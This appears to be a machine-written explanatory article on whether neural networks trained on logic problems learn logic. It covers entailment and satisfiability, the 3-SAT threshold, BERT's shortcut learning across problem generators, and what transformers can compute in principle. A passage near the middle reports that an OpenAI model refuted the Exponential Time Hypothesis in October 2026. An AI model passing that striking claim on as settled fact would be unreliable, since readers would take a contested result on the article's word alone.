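# Have neural models that solve logic problems learned logic?

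## Entailment, satisfiability, and what it would mean to learn them

Deductive logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises. Researchers use its problems to test neural networks, programs that learn a task by adjusting many internal values until their answers match a set of examples. A logic problem has one right answer, which a conventional program can compute, so the test does not depend on human judges. Most tests use one of two tasks. In an entailment task, the network reads premises and a conclusion and must answer whether the conclusion follows. In a satisfiability task, it reads a set of statements and must answer whether they could all be true together.

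Networks often do very well on such a test and then badly on another test of the same logic. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on problems that consist of facts and if-then rules. The model scored close to 100% on new problems from the program that had produced its training set, but close to chance on many problems from a different program. The same rules of logic applied to both sets of problems, so if the model had learned those rules, the change of program should have made no difference. They argue that the model had instead learned statistical features, which are countable properties of a problem, such as its number of if-then rules, that correlate with the right answer. Answering from such features instead of by deduction is called a shortcut.

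### One question in two forms

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every case in which all the premises are true. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (Richardson and Sabharwal, 2022) gives a small example. Alan is rough, and all rough people are green, so Alan is green. Bob is round, round people are big, and big people are not green, so Bob is not green. Both conclusions follow from the premises alone, regardless of what real people are like.

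A set of statements is satisfiable if some situation makes them all true, and unsatisfiable if none does. The two notions are tied together: an argument is valid exactly when its premises plus the negation of its conclusion are unsatisfiable. To see why, take the premises about Alan and add "Alan is not green". If the enlarged set were satisfiable, there would be a situation with true premises and a false conclusion, which is a counterexample to the argument. If the set is unsatisfiable, there is no counterexample, so the conclusion holds wherever the premises do, and that is what entailment means. (One odd consequence is that premises which already contradict each other entail everything.)

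A procedure that decides satisfiability also decides entailment, provided the language can negate a sentence. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann, 2022) uses this to drop the usual three-way sorting of arguments into entailment, contradiction and neither. When the premises are consistent, two satisfiability checks recover these categories. If adding the negated conclusion to the premises makes them unsatisfiable, the argument is an entailment. If adding the conclusion itself makes them unsatisfiable, it is a contradiction. If both enlarged sets are satisfiable, the argument is neither.

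### Clauses

Computer scientists usually write satisfiability problems as lists of clauses. A clause is an "or" of basic statements or their negations, and a formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. Hayes (1997), in *Can't Get No Satisfaction*, illustrates this with an embassy ball whose guest list has to please three royals:

- Peru or not Qatar
- Qatar or Romania
- not Romania or not Peru

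Each country is a variable, true if it gets an invitation. Two of the eight possible guest lists work: Peru and Qatar without Romania, or Romania alone. Either list is a witness, an assignment of true and false that makes the formula true and so proves it satisfiable. A witness is quick to check, but showing that none exists can take far more work, because it means ruling out every assignment, and their number doubles with each new variable.

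Each clause here has two parts, so this is a 2-SAT problem. In 3-SAT, each clause has three. A fast method exists for 2-SAT, but 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

A rule of the form "if A and B then C" is also a clause. It is false only when A and B are true and C is false, so it is equivalent to "not A or not B or C". Rules like this, with one positive conclusion, are called definite clauses, and a fact is a definite clause with no conditions. Definite clauses are much easier to reason with than clauses in general, because a simple procedure, forward chaining, settles every question about what they entail. It applies the rules to the known facts repeatedly until nothing new follows.

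### A problem with six rules

Suppose Alice is kind and Alice is tired, and these rules hold:

1. If Alice is kind, she is patient.
2. If Alice is patient and tired, she is quiet.
3. If Alice is quiet, she is careful.
4. If Alice is brave, she is loud.
5. If Alice is careful and kind, she is trusted.
6. If Alice is loud and trusted, she is famous.

It follows in four steps that Alice is trusted. In the first round only rule 1 applies, and it adds "patient". Rule 2 can then add "quiet", after which rule 3 adds "careful" and rule 5 adds "trusted". A further round adds nothing, because we have not established that Alice is brave or loud.

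There is a much simpler way to get the same answer. If a test has problems with one to six rules, and most of the six-rule problems happen to be provable, a network could count the rules and answer yes when there are six, without using their content.

If rule 3 is changed to "If Alice is brave, she is careful", forward chaining adds "patient" and "quiet" and then stops. It can't derive "careful", so it can't derive "trusted" either, and the answer is no. A situation in which Alice is kind, tired, patient and quiet, and nothing else, proves this, because every fact and rule holds in it but she is not trusted. The change leaves the number of facts, the number of rules and the length of each rule the same, so a network that relies on those counts will still answer yes. Two nearly identical problems with opposite correct answers, like these, form a matched pair.

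The link between rule count and answer also appears in real tests, because adding a rule to a set of premises never destroys an existing proof and sometimes creates a new one. Problems with more rules therefore tend to have more provable conclusions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, the answer was "provable" for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Similarly, in satisfiability tests, each added clause can only remove satisfying assignments, so long formulas tend to be unsatisfiable.

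### Where the problems come from

Hundreds of thousands of logic problems are too many to write by hand, so a program called the generator draws them at random. Its settings determine how often each kind of problem appears. A second program computes the right answers. Zhang and colleagues compute the answers by forward chaining in one of their generators, and Schlegel and colleagues use Vampire, an automatic theorem prover that either reports that a set of sentences is satisfiable or prints a proof of a contradiction.

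Even for a simple logic, there are several reasonable ways to generate random problems. Zhang and colleagues' "rule-priority" generator picks the number of properties (from 5 to 30), then the numbers of facts and rules, then the facts and rules themselves, and finally works out the answer they imply. Their "label-priority" generator first decides at random which properties are true and which are false, then draws facts and rules consistent with that decision. Both can produce every problem in the space, but they produce some kinds of problem with different frequencies. Training on problems from one and testing on problems from the other is therefore a distribution shift, in which the frequencies change but the rules for working out the correct answer stay the same.

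This notion is narrower than the one machine-learning researchers often have in mind. If a network trained to recognise cows from photographs of pastures fails on a cow at the beach, a reasonable explanation is that its training data included no beaches. That explanation is weaker with Zhang and colleagues' generators, which gave every kind of test problem some chance of appearing in training. That chance could be tiny, though, so the training data may still have included very few problems of the relevant kind.

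Zhang and colleagues calculated that if every possible problem were equally likely to be drawn, over 99.99% of the draws would have the maximum of 30 properties and 120 rules, because there are so many more ways to write a long problem than a short one. Every generator therefore reflects someone's choice about what to over-represent. Schlegel and colleagues, for instance, make 80% of the sentences in one of their datasets universal ("every artist is a beekeeper") and allow 0.8 nouns per sentence, because at that ratio about half of the sets of sentences are satisfiable. Neither number comes from logic, but a network trained on the resulting problems can pick up regularities that these choices create.

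Random drawing also tends to produce easy problems. Schlegel and colleagues measured difficulty by the length of the proof Vampire found. Depending on the type of sentence, between 29% and 86% of the unsatisfiable sets had proofs of at most 12 lines. They call this an overwhelming majority in every case, but 29% is a minority. Making the problems longer did not help, because most of the added sentences were not needed for the contradiction. A contradiction took 3.50 sentences on average in sets of 15 to 30 sentences, and 3.58 in sets of 30 to 45. Richardson and Sabharwal found that problems in RuleTaker, an earlier collection of English rule problems, also tended to be easy. On the median problem, a standard solver needed no guesses and hit no dead ends.

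### Backtracking and the satisfiability threshold

Guesses and dead ends make a satisfiability problem hard for a conventional solver. In the classic method, backtracking search, the solver gives one variable a value, simplifies the formula, and moves to the next variable until every clause is true or some clause can no longer be made true. At such a dead end, it returns to its most recent choice and tries the opposite value. If both values fail, it goes back further, and if it runs out of choices, the formula is unsatisfiable.

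On the embassy problem, Hayes starts by inviting Peru. "Peru or not Qatar" is now true and drops out, and "not Romania or not Peru" shrinks to "not Romania". Inviting Qatar makes the remaining two-part clause true. Inviting Romania then produces a contradiction, so the solver undoes that choice and leaves Romania out, which gives the first of the two guest lists. A well-known refinement avoids this wrong guess. Whenever a clause has shrunk to a single part, it makes that part true at once. Applied to facts and definite clauses, the refinement does the same thing as forward chaining, which is why a problem like the one about Alice needs no guessing.

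How much guessing a random 3-SAT formula needs depends mostly on its clause-to-variable ratio. The standard generator builds each clause by picking three different variables and negating each with probability one half. Hayes reports that almost any such formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses is satisfiable, while with 250 clauses satisfiable formulas are rare. A short calculation shows roughly why. A given assignment makes a random clause false only if all three parts come out false, which has probability 1/8, so a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses has on average

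$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m$$

satisfying assignments. For 50 variables that is about 2,800 with 200 clauses and about 3.6 with 250. An average of 3.6 may look like plenty, but a few formulas with very many satisfying assignments account for most of it, and the typical formula has none.

The change gets sharper as formulas grow. For large formulas, it happens at a ratio of about 4.27, the satisfiability threshold. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) gives 4.267. With only ten variables, a size common in tests of language models, the change is gradual.

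*Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, 1991) showed that the difficult cases of several NP-complete problems cluster around a transition of this kind. Well below the threshold, a formula has many satisfying assignments and a solver soon finds one. Well above it, contradictions appear after a few choices, so the solver can discard whole families of assignments. Near the threshold, many assignments almost work, and the solver follows one nearly to the end before it fails, then goes back and tries another. *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) showed in large-scale experiments that random formulas, which had often looked surprisingly easy, can be made hard with the right distribution and settings.

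This hardness has been observed in known solvers, but nobody has proved that formulas near the threshold are hard for every possible method, and the pattern varies with the method. Coarfa, Demopoulos and colleagues ran three solvers of different design and found that running time began to grow exponentially with the number of variables at a ratio near 3.8 for one, near 3 for another, and between 0.1 and 0.5 for the third, all below the threshold. In *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition*, Mu and Hoos found that running time at the threshold grew exponentially for backtracking solvers but only polynomially for solvers that start from a complete guess and repair it. Solvers of the second kind can find a witness but cannot show that none exists. Gent and Walsh (1996) found regions where formulas are usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard.

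A threshold also does not by itself show that a problem is hard. 2-SAT is easy, and Cheeseman and colleagues thought this fit with their finding that it has no threshold, but Hayes notes that later work found one.

The threshold also has a more modest use in testing networks, one that does not depend on any theory of hardness. If a test mixes 50-variable formulas of 200 and 250 clauses, a network can answer nearly all of it correctly by counting clauses. Near the threshold, about half the formulas are satisfiable, so the ratio of clauses to variables is almost useless for predicting the answer. Richardson and Sabharwal draw most of their problems from this region partly for that reason. They also argue that a model must solve the hardest instances to demonstrate an algorithmic skill. That seems necessary, but it is not sufficient, because a network could do well near the threshold by exploiting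 a subtler regularity, and formulas that are hard for a backtracking solver may not be hard for a network.

### Three things "has learned the principles" could mean

People who disagree about whether a network has learned logic are sometimes making different claims.

One claim is that the network answers correctly on every problem up to a stated size, say every problem with at most 30 properties and 120 rules. There are far too many such problems to test them all, so a test can only use a sample. If a network makes no mistakes on 8,000 problems drawn at random from a generator, one can be 95% confident that its error rate on problems from that generator is below about 0.04%. It could still fail on kinds of problems that the generator rarely produces. For example, if problems are drawn uniformly from the whole set, almost all of them have the maximum size, so a network that was right about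 those and wrong about all smaller ones would score above 99.99%.

A stronger-sounding claim is that the network is correct whatever generator produces the problems. Taken strictly, and for problems up to the same size, this is equivalent to correctness on every problem, because a generator could produce any single problem repeatedly and expose an error on it. In practice, researchers test a few generators and check whether accuracy holds up. A large drop on any of them is enough to refute correctness on every problem, provided the new problems stay within the stated size. Steady accuracy is encouraging, and more so the more the generators differ, but the network could still fail on generators nobody tried. A high score on only one distribution is weaker evidence.

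The remaining claim is that the network gets its answers by running an internal procedure that corresponds to valid inference, such as forward chaining or a search through assignments. Correct answers do not entail this. A table listing the answer to every problem up to some size would be correct whichever generator produced the problems, and it would contain no inference. No real network could store such a table, so near-perfect accuracy across very different generators would be decent evidence for some general procedure, though it would not show which one. Accuracy on one distribution is weaker evidence, because a shortcut may do nearly as well there.

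The internal claim can also be true of a network whose mistakes would refute the other two. Suppose a network applies rules correctly 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error ruins the proof. It will complete 96% of four-step proofs but only 37% of 100-step proofs, using the same procedure for both. Similarly, a network that can carry out only ten rounds of forward chaining will fail on proofs that need eleven, much as a person doing long division in their head fails on numbers too long to remember. Schlegel and colleagues write that low performance on a test indicates the lack of a capability, while high performance need not indicate its presence. For the internal claim, the first half needs a qualification, since a low score may come from problems that require more memory or steps than the network has.

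This defence covers only errors that increase with the amount of inference a problem requires. It does not cover a network that proves that Alice is trusted in the original problem and gives the same answer after the change to rule 3, because the altered problem takes fewer steps. If errors vary with the number of rules while proof length stays fixed, a shortcut is the better explanation.

There are also intermediate cases. Hazra and colleagues examined the written steps of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model (a language model trained to write out long intermediate steps before it answers). In one case, its steps had the form of an orderly search with backtracking, but it concluded that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable. We cannot tell from the written steps alone whether the network ran a real search that went wrong at some point or produced text that imitates one.

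## What transformers can compute in principle, and what training can find

BERT and the large language models that came after it are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which updates every token's vector with a weighted average of information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each vector separately. Training adjusts values called weights, which determine which tokens draw on which and how the feed-forward part transforms each vector. The designer fixes the number of layers in advance, 12 in the standard BERT, so a long problem gets no more layers than a short one.

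A transformer may fail a logic test because no setting of its weights would carry out the deduction, or because such a setting exists but training did not find it. Mathematicians can sometimes determine whether such a setting exists, most directly by writing one down. Researchers mostly need experiments to learn whether training finds it.

### One layer for each round of forward chaining

Zhang and colleagues constructed the weights by hand for their own problems about facts and if-then rules. They prove that in a BERT with $n$ layers, a single setting of the weights solves every problem that takes at most $n-2$ steps of forward chaining. The two extra layers process the text and output the answer.

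The reading layer gathers each rule into one vector with four slots, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. A rule with fewer than three conditions gets dummy ones that are always true, and a fact is a rule with only dummy conditions. Each slot holds a truth value and a string of numbers, called a signature, that identifies a property such as "patient".

Each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. Its attention part compares every condition with the conclusions of all the rules and brings over the truth value where the signatures match. Attention takes an average, so the copy is inexact. A condition that some fact or rule has already established gets a value between 0.8 and 1, and any other condition gets a value between 0 and 0.2. The feed-forward part adds up the three values to get a sum $s$ and computes

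$$10\,[\max(0,\, s-2.3) - \max(0,\, s-2.4)].$$

If all three conditions are true, the sum is at least 2.4, so the result is 1 and the conclusion becomes true. If any condition is false, the sum is at most 2.2 and the result is 0.

All the rules go through this at the same time, so the number of layers a problem needs depends on the number of rounds, not the number of rules. The problem about Alice takes four rounds, so six layers are enough. With the altered rule 3, the same weights never mark "careful" as true, and the answer is no.

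With the constructed weights, a 12-layer BERT solved every problem of up to ten steps. The problems in Zhang and colleagues' training experiments needed at most six, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the trained BERT's poor scores on problems from a generator it had not been trained on.

### Guessing and backtracking in writing

Forward chaining is not enough for 3-SAT, where a solver may have to guess values and undo its guesses. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, construct a transformer that guesses and backtracks in a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. The transformer writes one token at a time, and each new token is added to the input for the next pass through its layers. The tokens record each guess, the values that follow from it, and a backtrack marker at each dead end. The transformer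 finishes by writing whether the formula is satisfiable.

Each pass checks all the clauses at once. The construction represents a clause as a vector with one position for each variable and one for its negation, and the values assigned so far in a similar way. Multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding up the results gives the number of parts of the clause that are not yet false. If the count is zero, the search has hit a dead end, and if it is one, the remaining part has to be true. In the embassy problem, once Peru is on the guest list, the count for "not Romania or not Peru" is one, so Romania has to stay off.

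For formulas with up to $p$ variables, the construction needs seven layers and at most $p \cdot 2^{p+1}$ written tokens. That bound is about 42 million tokens for 20 variables, but on the formulas Pan and colleagues tried, the count stayed below $8p \cdot 2^{0.08p}$, which is fewer than 500 for 20 variables. They also built the network and ran it on 102,000 formulas with 4 to 20 variables, all close to the satisfiability threshold, and it made no mistakes.

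The theorem is "non-uniform", which means that it provides a different transformer for each limit on the size of the 3-SAT formula. The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of variables. One set of parameters cannot work for every size because attention always gives irrelevant tokens some weight, and the resulting errors become large enough to matter on longer formulas.

A non-uniform result, in which the networks for different input sizes need have nothing in common, can be very weak. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) point out in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that such a family of networks can "solve" problems that no program can solve. Pan and colleagues' result is more informative because one program generates the weights for whatever size the user chooses. Proving only that a network exists for each size would also be a weak result here, since a big enough table of answers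 would do. The theorem is interesting because seven layers and a modest number of weights are enough.

Pan and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers, with 70 million and 160 million weights, on formulas accompanied by a written record of a conventional solver's search. Each training set had 500,000 formulas of one of three kinds: random formulas, skewed formulas in which some variables and signs were more common than others, and matched pairs that differed in a single token. When the number of variables stayed within the training range, the networks answered correctly at least 99.1% of the time for every combination of training and test set. Counting clauses could not produce this result on the matched pairs, and memorising could not produce it either, since there are more than $10^{56}$ formulas with just six variables.

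This result looks very different from BERT's, which came from training on answers alone. The written steps probably explain some of the difference, but the two studies differ in other ways too. All of Pan and colleagues' formulas had between 4.1 and 4.4 clauses per variable, so their three generators may be more alike than Zhang and colleagues' two.

The written searches were also less reliable than the answers. A network trained on skewed formulas with 11 to 15 variables answered 99.8% of the matched-pair problems correctly, but only 86.1% of its searches contained no invalid step. It therefore reached the right answer through a search with at least one invalid step on more than one formula in eight.

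Accuracy fell steeply on formulas with more variables than the training set contained. A likely explanation is that the networks learned a version of the search tied to the lengths in the training set. Pan and colleagues take the drop as support for their theory, in which the size of the transformer depends on the number of variables, but that seems to give the theory too much credit. Their own construction handles 20 variables, so the theorem doesn't explain why a network trained on 11 to 15 variables should fail at 18. Unfamiliar variable names don't explain the failure either, because Pan and colleagues shuffled the names so that all 20 appeared in training.

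### When the problem outgrows the layers

Zhang and colleagues' construction handles $n-2$ steps, but some rules can be chained with fewer layers. If every rule has one condition, a layer can merge "if A then B" and "if B then C" into "if A then C". Each round of merging doubles the length of the chains that the merged rules cover, so a chain of 1,000 rules takes about 10 rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the chain, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rules with several conditions.

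Complexity theory gives a reason to think there is none. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth circuit of threshold gates can compute whatever a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes in one pass. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, and a circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's internal numbers grows only logarithmically with input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

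TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The version relevant here, "uniform" TC⁰, also requires a single simple program to generate the circuits for all input lengths. P is the class of problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in uniform TC⁰ is also in P, and most complexity theorists believe that P is larger, though no one has proved it.

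A problem in P is called P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it by a procedure that needs very little memory (*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, 2025). P-complete problems are the least likely in P to fit into a fixed number of parallel stages. One of them is satisfiability for Horn clauses, which have at most one unnegated variable. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every Horn satisfiability problem in one pass unless TC⁰ equals P.

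The same limit applies to entailment from definite clauses. A Horn clause without a positive part, such as "not A or not B", is equivalent to the rule "if A and B, then contradiction". A Horn formula is unsatisfiable exactly when forward chaining derives "contradiction", so a network that could decide every case of entailment from definite clauses could also decide whether any Horn formula is satisfiable.

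*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by counting memory. A program can simulate a single pass of a transformer using working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input length, because it can recompute intermediate values as needed. Computer scientists widely believe that this is too little memory to solve Horn problems or 2-SAT. So a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't solve even 2-SAT once the formulas are long enough.

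These results apply only to inputs above some unknown size, so they do not conflict with a 12-layer BERT that solves every ten-step problem. For the same reason, they cannot explain why a trained BERT fails on six-step problems.

A chain of thought lifts the limit, because the model runs through its layers again for every token it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof explicitly excludes a transformer that reads its own output. Given definite clauses, such a transformer could write down each conclusion as it derives it, and it would need to write at most one per variable. Pan and colleagues cite later proofs that a transformer can solve every problem in P if it may write a polynomial number of tokens. But the chain must be long enough. Peng and colleagues prove that a single-layer transformer needs more written steps to follow a long series of look-ups as the table grows. The one-pass limits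 therefore apply to networks that answer immediately, as BERT does, and not to reasoning models that write thousands of tokens first.

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve the satisfiability problem 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The model found a faster algorithm, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, verified the result. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the statement that Lean verified and found that it correctly expresses a running time below exponential. The limits above rely instead on TC⁰ being smaller than P, or on similar beliefs about memory, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT has no bearing on those beliefs. The refutation also doesn't establish that P equals NP, as the newsletter Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI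 just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

The refutation does undercut one remark by Pan and colleagues, who write that the NP-hardness of satisfiability implies exponentially many written steps in the worst case. If P differs from NP, NP-hardness rules out only a polynomial number of steps, and the running time that Lean verified lies between polynomial and exponential. The exponential worst case comes from backtracking search, and a transformer that followed a different procedure might avoid it. This makes no practical difference, since by Szeider's calculation the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

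### Rules that training never showed

Suitable weights exist, but BERT's training did not find them. This raises the question of whether training can produce anything other than interpolation, in which a network answers a new problem by its similarity to problems in the training set. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tested this with a rule on which interpolation provably fails.

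The task was to predict how a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes over four time steps. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. Gray withheld one of the eight possible three-cell patterns by ignoring the network's prediction during training wherever that pattern occurred.

Suppose the withheld pattern is 110, which should give 0. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell (010, 100 and 111) all give 1. The three that differ in two cells give 0, and the one that differs in all three gives 1. Let a method give each pattern a vote that depends on its similarity to 110, with weights $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge w_3 \ge 0$ for one, two and three differences. The net vote for the right answer is

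$$-3w_1 + 3w_2 - w_3 \le 0,$$

so similarity never favours the right answer. Gray proves that several other standard methods fail on this rule too, including decision trees.

Small two-layer transformers still recovered the missing output in 47 of 60 runs, where success meant getting at least 70% of the withheld cases right. They could do this because the network's predictions for one time step were its input for the next, so a wrong value for the withheld pattern led to later errors in cells that did count. In an earlier round with shorter training, only 8 of 80 runs succeeded. The 60 longer runs covered six of the eight patterns.

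In the other experiment, Gray withheld a combination of rules. The network received five integers that reflected two unknown operations applied in sequence, such as XOR followed by OR on binary digits. It had to name the operations, apply them, and write out the intermediate result. The seven operations make 49 ordered pairs. Gray withheld one pair at a time and trained on the other 48. On the withheld pairs, the transformers averaged 41.8%. The best interpolation method, kernel ridge regression, averaged 4.3%, and a nearest-neighbour method scored zero on every pair.

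The impossibility proof does not cover this experiment, so the case against interpolation is less strict here. It is still hard to see how similarity between whole problems could produce the withheld pair. Every answer in the training set came from one of the other 48 pairs, so a method that copies the answer to a similar problem can never give the withheld one. The transformer wrote the two operations as separate tokens and had seen each one paired with other operations, so it could combine them in a new way. The written steps also mattered. On one pair, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 29.1% when Gray trained the network to name the operations without working through the calculation.

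Gray also compared the transformers with a program that worked out a table for each operation from the training problems and then tried every pair. The program scored above 99% on all seven withheld pairs for which Gray reports its score, while the transformers scored between 11.6% and 73.2% on those pairs. The training data contained nearly everything needed to get the withheld pairs right, but the transformers often did not learn it. So training can produce more than interpolation, but how often it does so for logic problems is a separate question.

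Theoretical results show that some setting of BERT's weights solves short problems with definite clauses, so its failures on these problems are not due to a lack of capacity. We can infer little from this about what any particular network has learned, because very different weights can give the same answers on a given test.

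## Rule-chaining problems: the same logic drawn from a different generator

Two years before Zhang and colleagues reported BERT's failure on a second generator, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) reported in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* that RoBERTa, a larger and more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, could do this kind of deduction almost perfectly. They trained it on the RuleTaker problems, each of which gives a short English theory with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules, and a statement to judge true or false. In one theory, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green, and the network has to say whether "Bob is green" is true. A statement that does not follow from the theory counts as false.

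Accuracy was about 99% on new problems from the same generator. Clark and colleagues also trained some networks on short chains of rules and tested them on longer ones. A network trained on questions of at most three steps answered 98.8% of four-step questions and 97.6% of five-step questions correctly, which suggests that it had learned a procedure it could repeat. But a network trained on at most two steps answered only 71.1% of three-step questions and 37.2% of five-step questions correctly.

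A score of 37.2% is worse than guessing, and the reason affects how we should read the good scores. One network was trained only on questions it could answer by looking up a stated fact. It learned to treat everything else as false and scored 11.2% on five-step questions, so almost nine in ten of those questions must have been about statements that the theory proves or disproves. A network that assumed the statements in five-step questions to be provable would get nearly 89% of the questions right without any deduction. The score of 97.6% is still better than that, but it is less impressive than it looks next to a guessing rate of 50%.

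Clark and colleagues also ran a test close to a matched pair. They took 5,904 provable statements and removed one sentence at a time from each theory. If every proof needed the removed sentence, the answer should have changed from true to false, and it did in 81% of cases. In the rest, the network still answered "true" although no proof remained. If the sentence was irrelevant, the answer should have stayed the same, and the network was right over 99% of the time. Counting sentences can't explain this difference, because both kinds of removal shorten the theory by one sentence.

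There was another warning sign in a set of hand-written rules about electrical circuits. On the hardest of four versions, the network trained on chains of up to five steps scored 76.7%, while one trained on at most one step scored 97.5%. Almost all the errors involved a kind of question that the RuleTaker generator very rarely produced. Clark and colleagues left open whether their networks were reasoning, and claimed only that they reliably reproduced the answers of a formal reasoner. (Richardson and Sabharwal later built harder RuleTaker problems from random 3-SAT formulas.)

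### Two generators for one space of problems

Zhang and colleagues showed that even the claim about answers depends on the generator. Their problem set, SimpleLogic, is deliberately plain. Every problem is about Alice, and the properties are adjectives from a list of 150, so a typical rule reads "If tame, then friendly." Rules have one to three conditions, the meanings of the words don't matter, and no problem takes more than six steps. Even so, there are about $10^{360}$ possible problems, according to the talk *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?* by Van den Broeck (2023), one of Zhang's coauthors.

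The rule-priority generator picks facts and rules at random, so chance determines whether they prove the query, which is the property the question asks about. The label-priority generator first sorts the properties into levels and marks each one true or false at random. The true properties on the lowest level become the facts. Each property on a higher level gets a rule whose conditions come from the level below and have the same truth value as the property. For example, if "patient" is true and "loud" is false, both get a rule, but the conditions of the rule for "loud" never hold. The generator then adds more rules at random, rejecting any that would make a false property provable.

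BERT trained on hundreds of thousands of problems from each generator, with as many problems of one step count as of any other. The table shows its accuracy as a percentage.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
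| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered label-priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

After training on rule-priority problems, BERT solved 95.5% of six-step problems from the same generator but only 57.3% of those from the other one. The number of steps is the same, so it alone can't explain the difference. When BERT was trained on the other generator's problems and tested on rule-priority ones, accuracy fell to 53.0% at two steps and then rose back to 69.2% at six. A network that followed the right procedure but made occasional errors would get worse as the chains got longer.

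Each generator alone may be too narrow. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on a mixture of the two, and it did almost perfectly on new problems from the mixture. They then altered the label-priority generator slightly, so that problems tended to have more alternative proofs, and accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2%. They write that they found no evidence that enriching the training data further would produce a network that can reason. But they only went from one generator to two, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of training on many more.

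The 2023 conference version of the paper adds a second network, T5, a Google language model with a different design. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern, with near-perfect accuracy on problems from one generator and failure on problems from the other.

### Features that come with the logic

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to BERT's reliance on statistical features such as the number of rules. They call these features inherent because they come from entailment itself, in which adding a rule never destroys a proof. In most language datasets, shortcuts come instead from how people collected or labelled the examples, so more careful work could in principle remove them.

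The number of rules is only the simplest such feature. More facts also make a proof more likely. Rules with many conditions make it less likely, since all the conditions have to hold. Zhang and colleagues measure this with what they call the branching factor,

$$b = \frac{f + \text{total length of the rules}}{f + r},$$

where $f$ is the number of facts, $r$ is the number of rules, and a rule's length counts its conditions and its conclusion. The problem about Alice has two facts and six rules with a total length of 15, so $b = 17/8$. In the rule-priority data, queries are less often provable as $b$ rises. Features can also combine into stronger ones, and some may be too complicated for anyone to think of.

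The argument that these features are inherent has a gap, though. Adding a rule to a problem can't make a provable query unprovable, but whether long problems are more often provable than different, shorter ones depends on how the generator draws them. Zhang and colleagues found that the trend holds for both of their generators and for uniform sampling, but that its shape differs between them.

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) measured more of these features on its own versions of the two datasets. The table shows each feature's correlation with whether the query is provable, on a scale from −1 to 1.

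| Feature | Rule-priority | Label-priority |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | 0.416 |
| Number of facts | 0.123 | −0.171 |
| Rules per fact | −0.139 | 0.437 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | 0.090 |

Two of the four features change sign between the generators. The number of rules that conclude the query is the best predictor in the rule-priority data but almost useless in the label-priority data, presumably because that generator gives supporting rules to false properties too. A network that counted those rules would do fairly well on the first dataset and little better than chance on the second.

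### Removing one feature, then several

To test whether BERT relied on the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rule-priority data. For each number of rules, they discarded problems until half of the remaining ones were provable. When one answer is rare, this discards most of the problems. Only 339 of 2,322 problems with 80 rules would remain, and problems with many rules would almost disappear from the training set. To keep them as common as before, the generator has to draw many more problems initially.

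How many more is easy to work out. Suppose a share $p$ of the problems with some feature is provable, and $p$ is more than half. To end up with $N$ such problems, half of them unprovable, we need $N/2$ unprovable ones, but a batch of $N$ contains only $(1-p)N$. The generator must therefore draw

$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many problems. For 80 rules, where 92.7% of the queries are provable, $k$ is about 7. Zhang and colleagues drew ten times as many as before, 5.6 million in all, and balanced every number of rules up to 80, which covers 90% of the problems. By their estimate, going up to 110 rules would have taken more than 100 times the original amount.

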